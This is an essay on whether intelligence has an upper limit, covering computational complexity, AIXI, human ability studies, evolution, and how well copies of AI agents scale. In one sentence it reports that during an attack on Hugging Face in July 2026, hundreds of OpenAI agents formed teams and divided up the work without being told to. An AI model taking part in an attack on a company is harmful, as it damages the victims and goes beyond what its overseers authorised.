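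The discovery has no practical use so far. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Claude models, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats existing ones. He concluded that for general 3-SAT, no algorithm built the same way could help with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

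The refutations may also need correction. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean, and that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT would lead an outside review. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as refuted, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the results as claims, as Eurasia Review still did in December. Impagliazzo told AFP that there would be "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

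If the proofs hold, they support Branwen's point that a limit can disappear because the conjecture behind it was false. But AI models have also produced claimed proofs of new limits. In November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI presented a proof that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices, a central operation in neural networks, grows as n^2.25 under the best possible method. Doubling n would then multiply the work by 4.8 under that method, compared with 8 under the schoolbook method.

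As far as anyone knows, quantum computers would not remove the barrier either. For a plain search through 2^n possibilities, they need about 2^(n/2) steps, which at best doubles the n they can handle. Another AI-assisted proof implies that quantum computers offer no exponential advantage on problems without special structure, if we measure the work by how often a computer reads the input. The proof had not yet passed peer review when Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) described it.

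### The best possible agent

Another way to find the limit of intelligence is to define the best possible agent and work out what it could not do. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.

AIXI starts with every program that might describe its world and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After each observation, it raises the weight of programs that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward, averaged across all the programs by weight.

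Suppose a lamp has flashed red, green, red, green. One program alternates the colours forever. Another, 10 bits longer, alternates them for four flashes and then stays green. Both fit the flashes so far, but the longer program has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, so AIXI predicts red. If the lamp flashes green, AIXI drops the first program.

No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, but this doesn't make AIXI the best at every task. Suppose a game has 100 rounds, and the prize is either always behind the left-hand door or always behind the right-hand one, with equal probability. AIXI has to guess in the first round. If it starts with the left-hand door, it wins 100 prizes if they are on the left and 99 if they are on the right, an average of 99.5. An agent that always opens the right-hand door averages only 50, but it beats AIXI when the prizes are on the right, because it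 wins all 100. No strategy can average more than 99.5, because even the most intelligent agent can't know where the prize is before it opens the first door.

This is why even AIXI has to learn from experience. Genewein and colleagues note that comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained language model would be unfair, because the language model has already read much of the internet. A fair comparison gives both the same data. AIXI's way of predicting makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable worlds, so it sets a limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence.

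Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to find the shortest program that produces some data. That would require knowing which of the shorter programs ever finish, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the amount the simplest versions need grows very rapidly with each equal gain in intelligence.

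AIXI is also an upper bound on a particular average, which may not be the one that matters. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a different language changes the weights in the average. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI stick to a fixed routine and never explore. The average also includes countless worlds unlike ours, and an agent designed for our world might do better in it. AIXI's score is the maximum for intelligence in this sense, but nobody can calculate how far below it people are.

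### Lower ceilings

Ord lists several limits that could stop AI from improving long before it approached AIXI. He observes that people sometimes assume instead that an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then describe the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

The first limit is resources. The solar system has only one of our galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. If a mind that used a whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that used a single star, that greater intelligence would be out of reach for a very long time.

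Hardware and algorithms could impose even lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows. If chips became 100 times more efficient than the H100 and then stopped improving, they would be about 2,500 times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows, on the assumptions above. The best possible neural network may also use a chip much less efficiently than some design nobody has thought of.

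Training data could also run short, especially for skills that people find hard to put into words and for knowledge that depends on local circumstances. An AI could therefore be highly capable overall but lack certain skills. Ord adds that progress might stall even earlier because of flaws in the AI that started the process.

The lowest of these ceilings determines where progress stops, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels. But such a ceiling may be temporary, whereas the speed of light is fixed. A new type of chip raises the hardware ceiling, and new experience can supply missing data.

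### What the limits imply about the human level

None of the physical limits is near the human level. Biology requires the brain to run on about 20 watts, fit through the birth canal and send signals along slow nerve fibres, but a data centre has none of these restrictions.

The limits of logic apply to people and machines alike, but this does not show that the two are equally capable in practice. Some people argue that they must be equals because, if both are general-purpose computers, a person could in principle think anything that an AI could. That argument assumes unlimited time and memory, so it reveals little about what a person can do in a lifetime. *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might also come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist.

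Complexity theory comes closest to supporting a ceiling near human ability. If people solved an exponentially hard problem almost as well as possible, even a million times more computing power would improve the results only slightly. But people rarely perform that well. Go is at least as hard as the problems in NP when the board can be any size, yet AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human players. In a passage that Branwen quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that to defeat humanity, machines would need only better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution, not perfect solutions.

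A general ceiling near the human level would therefore have to come from somewhere else. It could be one of Ord's lower ceilings, or human minds may already be close to the best possible at turning experience into skill, as Chollet's view of intelligence allows. We also cannot tell from the limits set by physics, logic and computational complexity whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing that people hope for. Genewein and colleagues give the example of curing ageing, which no known law forbids, but that does not mean that any mind could find a way to do it.

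## Are human minds already close to the best possible?

François Chollet has argued that intelligence has an upper limit and that clever people are already fairly near it. In posts of March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and wrote that people wrongly picture it as a quantity without a maximum, like height. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder. A ball can't be more than perfectly round, and once it is nearly round, further polishing changes little.

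According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, Chollet defined intelligence in a 2019 paper as how efficiently a system acquires skills at unfamiliar tasks. This efficiency is a ratio of skill to experience. Suppose the best possible learner would need 10 rounds of practice to master a new game. If a clever person needs 12, a machine can save at most two rounds. If the person needs 1,000, a machine could learn a hundred times faster. AIXI, the theoretical best agent, implies that some limit of this kind exists. But the limit in this example is 10 rounds in both cases, so knowing that there is one doesn't tell us how close people are to it.

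Chollet accepts that clever individuals are not quite at the limit. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from tools. The posts Smith quotes don't measure how far people fall short. Even a small shortfall can matter, just as a ball round enough for football is not round enough for a precision bearing.

The best evidence against Chollet would be a machine that mastered many kinds of unfamiliar task with far less practice than the most able people need, without knowing more at the start. Today's language models can't do this. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large models on trillions. People are therefore the most efficient language learners we know of, although evolution gave them a head start. But much more efficient learners may still be possible.

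### Judgement from sparse data

Smith had made a narrower conjecture a year earlier. He suggested that people specialise in finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and putting them into words. People may be close to the theoretical maximum at these tasks but far below it at mathematics. This would explain why chatbots have improved so much at mathematics and programming but don't seem much more intelligent in conversation. His example is Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" if asked where to get lunch.

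The conjecture is plausible because a small amount of data contains little information. Suppose half of all diners like a restaurant, and we ask four of them at random. The share of those four who liked it will typically differ from the true share by about 25 percentage points. If we know nothing else about the restaurant, no amount of intelligence will extract a much better estimate from four answers. To halve the error, we would have to ask 16 people.

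The lunch example is weaker than it looks. Lunch is an easy problem, and people judge a recommendation by their own taste, so they might not notice a much better one. Tao's ordinary advice would show only that mathematical skill doesn't transfer to choosing restaurants, not that nobody could give better advice.

Where researchers can check judgements against outcomes, experts often fail to use all the information they have. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those of formulas and other mechanical rules. The mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. So the clinicians' predictions were not as accurate as possible, though the best possible predictions may not be much more accurate than theirs.

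To test Smith's conjecture fairly, researchers could give an AI and experienced people the same limited information and ask them to predict measurable results, such as which job applicants will do well. If the AI won by a wide margin on many such tasks, Smith would be wrong. His conjecture would be much more plausible if the margin stayed small while machines kept improving at everything else.

### Why evolution stopped where it did

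Natural selection provides another reason to suspect a limit. Cleverer ancestors presumably solved more problems and raised more children, so selection should have increased intelligence until further increases stopped helping. If that happened at the human level, there may not be much more to gain.

The trouble with this argument is that the stopping point depends on costs as well as benefits. In a simple model, an animal with an amount of brain x gets a benefit of 2√x and pays a cost of c × x. Selection stops when a little more brain adds as much cost as benefit:

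1/√x = c, so x = 1/c²

If c falls from 1 to 0.1, the best amount of brain rises from 1 to 100, even though each addition still brings less benefit than the one before. The fact that selection stopped at the human level shows only that more brain would have burdened our ancestors more than it helped them.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg proposed a test for claims that people can improve on evolution: if a change would be so beneficial, why haven't we already evolved that way? They had drugs and genetic changes in mind, but the question applies equally to machines. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) give three kinds of good answer: conditions have changed, evolution could not have produced the improvement, or what benefits our genes differs from what we value.

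The most obvious change in conditions is in the supply of energy. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy (60 percent in newborns), and food was often scarce for our ancestors. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and a longer childhood, which would have allowed more growth after birth, was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues report that brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.4, so it accounts for about 16 percent of the variation between people. This suggests that larger brains would have brought our ancestors some benefit without these constraints, none of which applies to a machine.

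Evolution also had to build brains from living cells. It could not replace neurons with electronic circuits, however useful, because every intermediate form had to survive and reproduce. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a judgement made in half a second can involve only a hundred or so steps in sequence.

What helps people solve problems can also differ greatly from what helps them pass on their genes, so natural selection need not reward the abilities that produce theorems. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed 380 Americans who had scored in the top 0.01 percent for their age on tests of mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By their early thirties, about half had doctorates. The men had an average of 0.61 children and the women 0.44, compared with 1.59 for all American women aged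 30 to 34. Some of them may have had children later, and modern birth rates are a poor guide to prehistoric ones.

These considerations suggest that people are closer to the maximum at some tasks than at others. Bostrom and colleagues note that natural selection has done little to improve literacy and formal mathematics, and they think fairly minor changes to the brain might improve both greatly. Selection had far longer to improve how people judge one another. We would then expect machines to overtake people easily at mathematics and programming but to struggle at everyday judgement, which roughly matches the record up to 2026. The evolutionary argument therefore supports Smith's conjecture better than Chollet's more general claim. However, it applies to judgement in small groups of hunter-gatherers, not to modern decisions such as choosing between two cancer drugs.

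There is little reason to expect the first species that could build a civilisation to have close to the maximum possible intelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that humans are probably closer to the minimum intelligence needed to build one, because they started as soon as they were able to.

### Trade-offs inside the mind

A mind might also be unable to improve one ability without harming another. Persistence is a simple example. Suppose that after t minutes at a bush, a forager has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, and that the next bush is five minutes' walk away. She gathers fastest if she leaves each bush after about three minutes. She gathers 28 percent less per hour if she leaves after one minute, and 36 percent less if she stays for ten.

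Drugs that increase attention seem to work in a similar way. In a 2005 experiment by Randall, Shneerson and File, modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues found in 2009 that amphetamine helped weaker performers at a word-association task but made stronger performers do worse. An unusually good memory can also cause problems. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit, found faces hard to remember because they looked different to him with each change of expression.

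These cases show that it is hard to improve a brain by increasing one trait. They don't show that intelligence is harmful beyond some point, because a more intelligent forager would be better at judging when to leave a bush, rather than staying longer at every one. A conflict between two abilities also depends on a fixed budget of energy or brain tissue, and an engineer with more hardware can give more to both.

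### What differences among people show

If the cleverest people were close to a ceiling, differences in ability among them should have little effect on what they achieve. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted Americans since the 1970s, allows a direct test. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes results for more than 2,300 participants in the top 1 percent of ability. They took the SAT, an exam for university applicants, at about 13, several years younger than usual, so few reached the maximum score. Researchers divided them into quarters by score and compared their careers more than 25 years later.

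In the top quarter, 13.2 percent had obtained a patent and 10.5 percent had an income in the top 5 percent of the American population. Both figures were 4.8 percent in the bottom quarter. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. They add that researchers found similar differences after controlling for education level and university quality.

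Popular accounts often exaggerate these results by confusing odds with probabilities. RIOT IQ, which sells an intelligence test, says the top quarter were 3.01 times more likely to obtain patents, but that is the ratio of the odds. The ratio of the probabilities is 2.75. The difference is larger for more common achievements. The odds ratio for doctorates is 3.56, so if 25 percent of the bottom quarter had earned a doctorate, 54 percent of the top quarter would have, or 2.2 times as many.

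The advantage seems to continue at still higher scores. In the group that Lubinski and colleagues followed, 52 percent of the men and 54 percent of the women had earned doctorates, compared with 28 and 24 percent in the study's earlier groups, who were in the top 1 percent. Doctorates are not an independent measure of what ability achieves, because universities select students partly by tests like the SAT, but patents are better in this respect.

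In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) examined the whole range of cognitive ability, using four representative studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth. For most outcomes, including education, work and health, they found either a roughly straight-line benefit or almost no relationship. Ability explained on average between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation, depending on the outcome. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line typically explained only another 0.1 percent, and they found no point at which higher ability became useless or harmful. However, a representative sample of this size contains only about 49 people in the top 0.1 percent, so the evidence about this top group comes mainly from the studies of gifted children.

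### Why income can give a different answer

A Swedish study appears to contradict these results. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of about 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, higher than about 84 percent of men. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them in pay. According to Linköping University (2023), ability also did not explain differences in prestige between leading occupations such as accountant, doctor and judge. The researchers thought family resources or luck were more likely causes of extreme success (Fortune, 2023).

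This study measures the ability of the highest earners, whereas the studies of gifted children measure how much the ablest people achieve. If 10 percent of 1,000 brilliant people become top earners, along with 2 percent of 20,000 merely bright people, a brilliant person is five times as likely to become one. But the merely bright would still make up 400 of the 500 top earners, because there are so many more of them. The average ability of top earners can therefore be modest even when exceptional ability is a large advantage. This doesn't fully explain why average ability stops rising with pay, which suggests that other factors decide who gets the very highest wages.

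The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found none in similar Finnish records. Average ability was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1 percent, so it rose faster towards the top. Terviö counted business income as well as wages, but he called the reason for the difference from the Swedish result a mystery, and his paper was a preliminary draft. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also noted that the Swedish study covered only men and only cognitive skills.

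Income is a poor measure of problem-solving. Pay depends on someone's industry, bargaining position and willingness to work long hours, and a mathematician may receive nothing for a theorem that others use for centuries. Patents reward new ideas more directly, but mostly in technical fields. Lubinski and colleagues compared their gifted group with students from leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and found that 27 percent of the graduate students held patents, compared with 15 percent of the gifted group. But nearly all the people who earned $250,000 or more were in the gifted group. These results reflect the careers people chose as well as their ability. Test scores have a different weakness, since they cannot exceed the maximum mark.

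We could learn little about minds outside the human range even from perfect data on people. IQ is a measure of rank, and by definition an IQ of 200 would occur in about one person in 80 billion, roughly ten times the number alive, so the scale can't meaningfully score a mind that outperforms everyone. Extrapolating from people can also lead us to underestimate or overestimate such minds. A study of the cleverest chimpanzees would not have predicted what a species with brains three times as large could do, and the benefits of greater ability, though steady among humans, could level off just beyond the human range. The human studies are still evidence against the idea that extra ability has already stopped being useful for the cleverest people.

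### Would a limit lie near the human level?

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect AI to level off close to the human range. They point out in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that biological brains have limitations that machines lack. If the limit on intelligence could lie anywhere, it would be a strange coincidence for it to lie just above the human level.

Human minds being near the limit would be less of a coincidence if evolution had pushed them towards it, as it has with some other abilities. A light-sensitive cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Evolution has not come close to the limit for speed on land, where a cheetah reaches about 100 kilometres an hour but a jet-powered car has exceeded 1,200. The reply by Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore a good reason not to assume a nearby limit, but we still have to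 find out how close evolution has brought each mental ability to its limit.

Computer programs now far surpass the best humans at chess and Go, even though people had studied both games for centuries and professionals had devoted their lives to them. After losing to a version of AlphaGo, the leading Go player Ke Jie wrote that no human had touched even the edge of the truth of Go. Experts can therefore be far from the limit without realising it, which is a reason to distrust any impression that human judgement is nearly as good as possible.

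These games don't refute Chollet, because his claim concerns how efficiently a mind learns. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. A person who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000, roughly a ninetieth as many. The program became far more skilful than any human while learning less from each game. A limit on how efficiently a mind learns therefore doesn't limit its skill when practice is plentiful.

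Mathematics supports Yudkowsky and Soares too, since AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and its Navier–Stokes result had eluded generations of experts. But these successes may also be due more to the amount of thinking than to its quality. The Navier–Stokes run produced more words than a person could speak in a thousand years without stopping. Machines can easily generate huge numbers of practice games and attempted proofs, but not clinical trials or elections, so how much a mind learns from each observation matters far more in medicine and politics.

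## Can speed and many copies make up for a limit on single minds?

The usual reply to the claim that single minds have a limit is that software can run faster than a brain, and that a company that has trained one capable AI can run a million copies of it. Even if each copy were only as clever as an able person, together they might outperform any group of people.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power. An AI can take in and produce information much faster than a person, and current models read several books in seconds. It can also think faster and hold far more in its working memory. It can move to a better computer, perhaps while running. People can copy it along with everything it has learned, then pause and restart the copies as needed. The copies can also share what they learn. A surgeon takes decades to learn her skill and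 can't pass it on directly, but a thousand copies of an AI could each practise for a year and pool the results. François Chollet thinks tools can give people most of the extra speed and memory, but tools can't copy a trained person.

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, it will grow 10-billion-fold. For every copy of an AI that runs today, developers could then run more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues say a single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies.

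Their benchmark for superintelligence is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in that time. A million copies at expert level, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do the same amount in 11 days. The copies could therefore easily match the amount of work, but it is much less clear that they could organise it as well as the experts would, or that more work can substitute for a better mind.

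### When more attempts help

The simplest way to use copies is to have them all try the same problem. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that a reliable check identifies any correct answer. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. If p is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of success and 3,000 have a 95 percent chance.

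Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose the AI's way of thinking suits only one problem in ten. Each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time on those problems and never on the others. The average success rate is still 0.001, but now only 10 percent of the problems are solved, whether the AI makes 1,000 attempts or a billion.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer. If nobody can, and we choose one of the 1,000 answers at random, our chance of success falls back to 0.001. Voting doesn't help if most of the copies give the same wrong answer. Even a fairly good check may not be enough. If it accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts, on average one correct answer and about ten wrong ones will pass.

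If a single attempt has no chance of solving a problem, having many copies try it won't help. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this point about speed in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A true ceiling on single minds would leave some problems that no number of attempts could solve.

Copies can do much better if they can check partial results. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each step. Even a billion copies working separately have almost no chance of completing it. If the copies can recognise a correct step and pass it on, they need about 1,000 attempts per step, or 20,000 in total. A single copy that could check its own steps would also need about 20,000 attempts, so the extra copies only make the proof quicker.

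### Sooner, more or harder

More copies can finish a job sooner, do more jobs, or solve problems that no single copy could. People often treat evidence for one of these gains as evidence for the others.

The easiest use of many copies is to do more jobs. If a million customers each want a letter answered, a million copies can answer them without cooperating, and output rises in proportion to the number of copies. Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion, compares this to a way of manufacturing more land in any city. Investors can add machine minds by building data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

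Adding copies helps less when their jobs depend on one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased a group from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but the agents struggled to handle one another's requests in time. On the study's measure of efficiency, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent and o3-mini from 95.4 to 46.8 percent.

There is also good evidence that many copies working together finish sooner than one. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Going from 1 to 10 agents brought the largest improvement. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

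Toby Ord measures this kind of gain with an exponent that economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, which also represents duplicated effort in Jones's growth model. If the exponent is 1, doubling the number of workers doubles the speed. Understanding AI reports that Ord estimates it at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about what economists find for human teams.

If his range holds for the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, they worked between 100 and 630 times as fast as one agent. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years to do what the group did in 88 hours. If the agents had never duplicated any work, it would have needed 100 years. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI used a different model and the exponent may change in a group that large.

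Speeding up one copy has an advantage over adding more copies, because it also speeds up reasoning that has to happen in order. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the thinking is sequential, no number of copies can finish more than ten times faster than one copy. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports a similar pattern, in which teams of agents did much better than single agents on tasks that divide easily, but sometimes did worse on tasks where each step depends on the last.

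It is harder to show that a group can solve problems beyond any single copy. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in Understanding AI, gives the use of many agents less than 10 percent of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result and the underlying model most of it. He thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI has not run that experiment, which would be expensive.

A Stanford study also found that a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team with the same amount of computing power, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The researchers compared one agent with five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning. Teams lose information whenever one member passes work to another, while a single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning. But teams did better when the researchers heavily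 corrupted the text that the agents had to read.

That exception matters because long jobs produce a lot of distracting text. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that letting an agent work for longer usually helped at first, but then stopped helping or made the results worse. The agents failed some problems that they had solved in shorter runs, because the record of their earlier work interfered with their reasoning. An agent with this weakness could not work alone for six years on Navier–Stokes. A team can divide the job into pieces that each fit in one agent's memory, and so succeed where a single copy fails in practice, even if one copy could come up with every idea in the solution.

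The most direct evidence for a new ability comes from researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2026, they reported that teams of agents beat individual agents on certain tests, even when the individuals had plenty of time and computing power. There was one task that only the team could finish. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, like the 20-step proof in the earlier example. Understanding AI notes that this result may not extend beyond a few cases.

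Greater speed can also lead to greater ability later, because a group of agents that runs more AI research experiments may help produce a cleverer model, even if the agents themselves don't become cleverer. Brown doesn't expect this to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he doesn't rule out three times faster.

### From a hundred agents to a billion

Some forecasts rely on enormous numbers of agents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. Both men assume that each agent is already exceptional, so neither scenario shows what billions of human-level agents could do.

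In October 2026, Naam reviewed the experiments on groups of agents and compared them with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. He concluded that extra agents are useful mainly for speed, and that their help in solving harder problems often shrinks very quickly as more are added, and may stop altogether.

Naam distinguishes several rates at which returns can diminish. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in agents adds a fixed amount of output. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic or even weaker returns.

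The models Ord criticises assume far larger gains from adding researchers. In one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. The table compares these assumptions with Ord's range and with a logarithmic rule in which each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds as much output as one agent produces alone.

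| Assumption | Output of 100 agents (one agent = 1) | Output of a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 570 | over 2 trillion |
| Eth and Davidson | 100 | 1 billion |
| Ord, exponent 0.7 | 25 | 2 million |
| Ord, exponent 0.5 | 10 | 32,000 |
| Logarithmic | 3 | 10 |

Ord's figures and the logarithmic rule don't necessarily conflict, because Ord estimates how much sooner a group finishes, while Naam mainly asks whether the group can solve harder problems.

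Naam extends his curves from 100 agents to a billion, a ten-million-fold extrapolation. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result. Test scores can also exaggerate the slowdown, since a group that already solves 90 percent of a test's problems has little room to raise its score, however capable it becomes.

Ordinary work at OpenAI gives his scepticism some support. Naam reports that token use per researcher there rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A power law fitted to those two numbers has an exponent of about 0.1. This is not a clean test of parallel agents, because a chip shortage may have limited the number of experiments, and better planning may have made each one more valuable.

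Weak returns of this kind would make an intelligence explosion much less likely. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but takes 20 percent more research than the one before. After ten doublings, there are about 1,000 times as many researchers. Under the logarithmic rule in the table, they produce only four times as much research, while the next doubling needs 6.2 times as much as the first did, so progress has slowed by about a third. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that forecasters need to estimate both how much research effort technology will supply and how much people can use at once.

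Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is not sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving. If single models are still getting smarter, developers don't need groups of agents to make up for a limit on single models.

### Can identical copies form a good organisation?

Human groups can achieve far more than their members could separately. Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten workers who divided the job into steps made about 48,000 pins a day. He thought none of them could have made even 20 a day alone, so by his estimate, working together made each person at least 240 times as productive. Krier (2025) argues that most innovations come from cooperation and competition among people, not from a single genius, although he adds that smarter agents would still help.

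People specialise partly because nobody lives long enough to master medicine, law and engineering. An AI that has already learned all three gains less from dividing work among its copies. But Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could give one copy many lifetimes of simulated experience in a narrow field, then run as many copies of that specialist as they need.

Diversity is harder to obtain. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, averaging the estimates of N copies is only as accurate as averaging this many independent estimates:

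N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1 between copies, 10 copies are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, 100 to 9.2, and a million to just under 10. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Some teams have a hard limit, while others keep gaining from new members. The effect is named after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found about a century ago that men pulling a rope in a group of eight each pulled about half as hard as they did alone.

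Experiments with identical agents show similar losses. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested three models on seven tasks and found that success rates rose with the first few agents and then levelled off. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that extra copies can even reduce accuracy. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell by 27.45 percent as the team grew from one copy to eight. Token use rose with the square of the number of copies, so a team ten times as large would use about 100 times as many tokens.

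Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested different group sizes in their Flag Game, in which each AI agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. That number doesn't carry over to tasks in general, and many jobs don't require everyone to agree. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that teams combining different models did better than teams of one model, and that clear instructions mattered more than extra agents.

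A good structure can prevent some of these losses. In a company, for example, employees don't all have to talk to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures and found that errors spread less when a central agent checked the work. It also found that coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task.

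Many of these experiments used models that had learned to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would start training models to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate instructions. OpenAI now does this for some of its models, according to Brown, who says that earlier reasoning models lost concentration when they received messages from other agents. During the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who has published research on management says he had expected that people would have to design such organisations, at least for a while.

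Training of this kind may make coordination much easier, so the older experiments probably underestimate what new groups can do. It is less likely to remove mistakes that all the copies share, because the copies learned from the same data. Combining models from several companies would help, although those models also learn from much of the same text. Human researchers with rival theories have a strong motive to find each other's mistakes, but developers would have to create that rivalry among copies deliberately.

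## How much of the future can any mind predict?

A billion well-organised copies of an AI could still reason only from the evidence someone had collected. They could not remove the irreducible error, the error that remains even when a forecaster uses that evidence as well as possible. If people already come close to that minimum error on some task, a superintelligence with the same information could do only slightly better.

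### Why a perfect reasoner still errs

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and a forecaster knows this but nothing else about the next toss. The best possible forecast is a 70 percent chance of heads, yet three tosses in ten will come up tails.

Forecasters usually measure such errors with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 after heads and 0.7² = 0.49 after tails, which averages 0.21 over many tosses. In general, if the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

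p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p × (1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (q − p)² is the forecaster's own mistake.

| Forecast of heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

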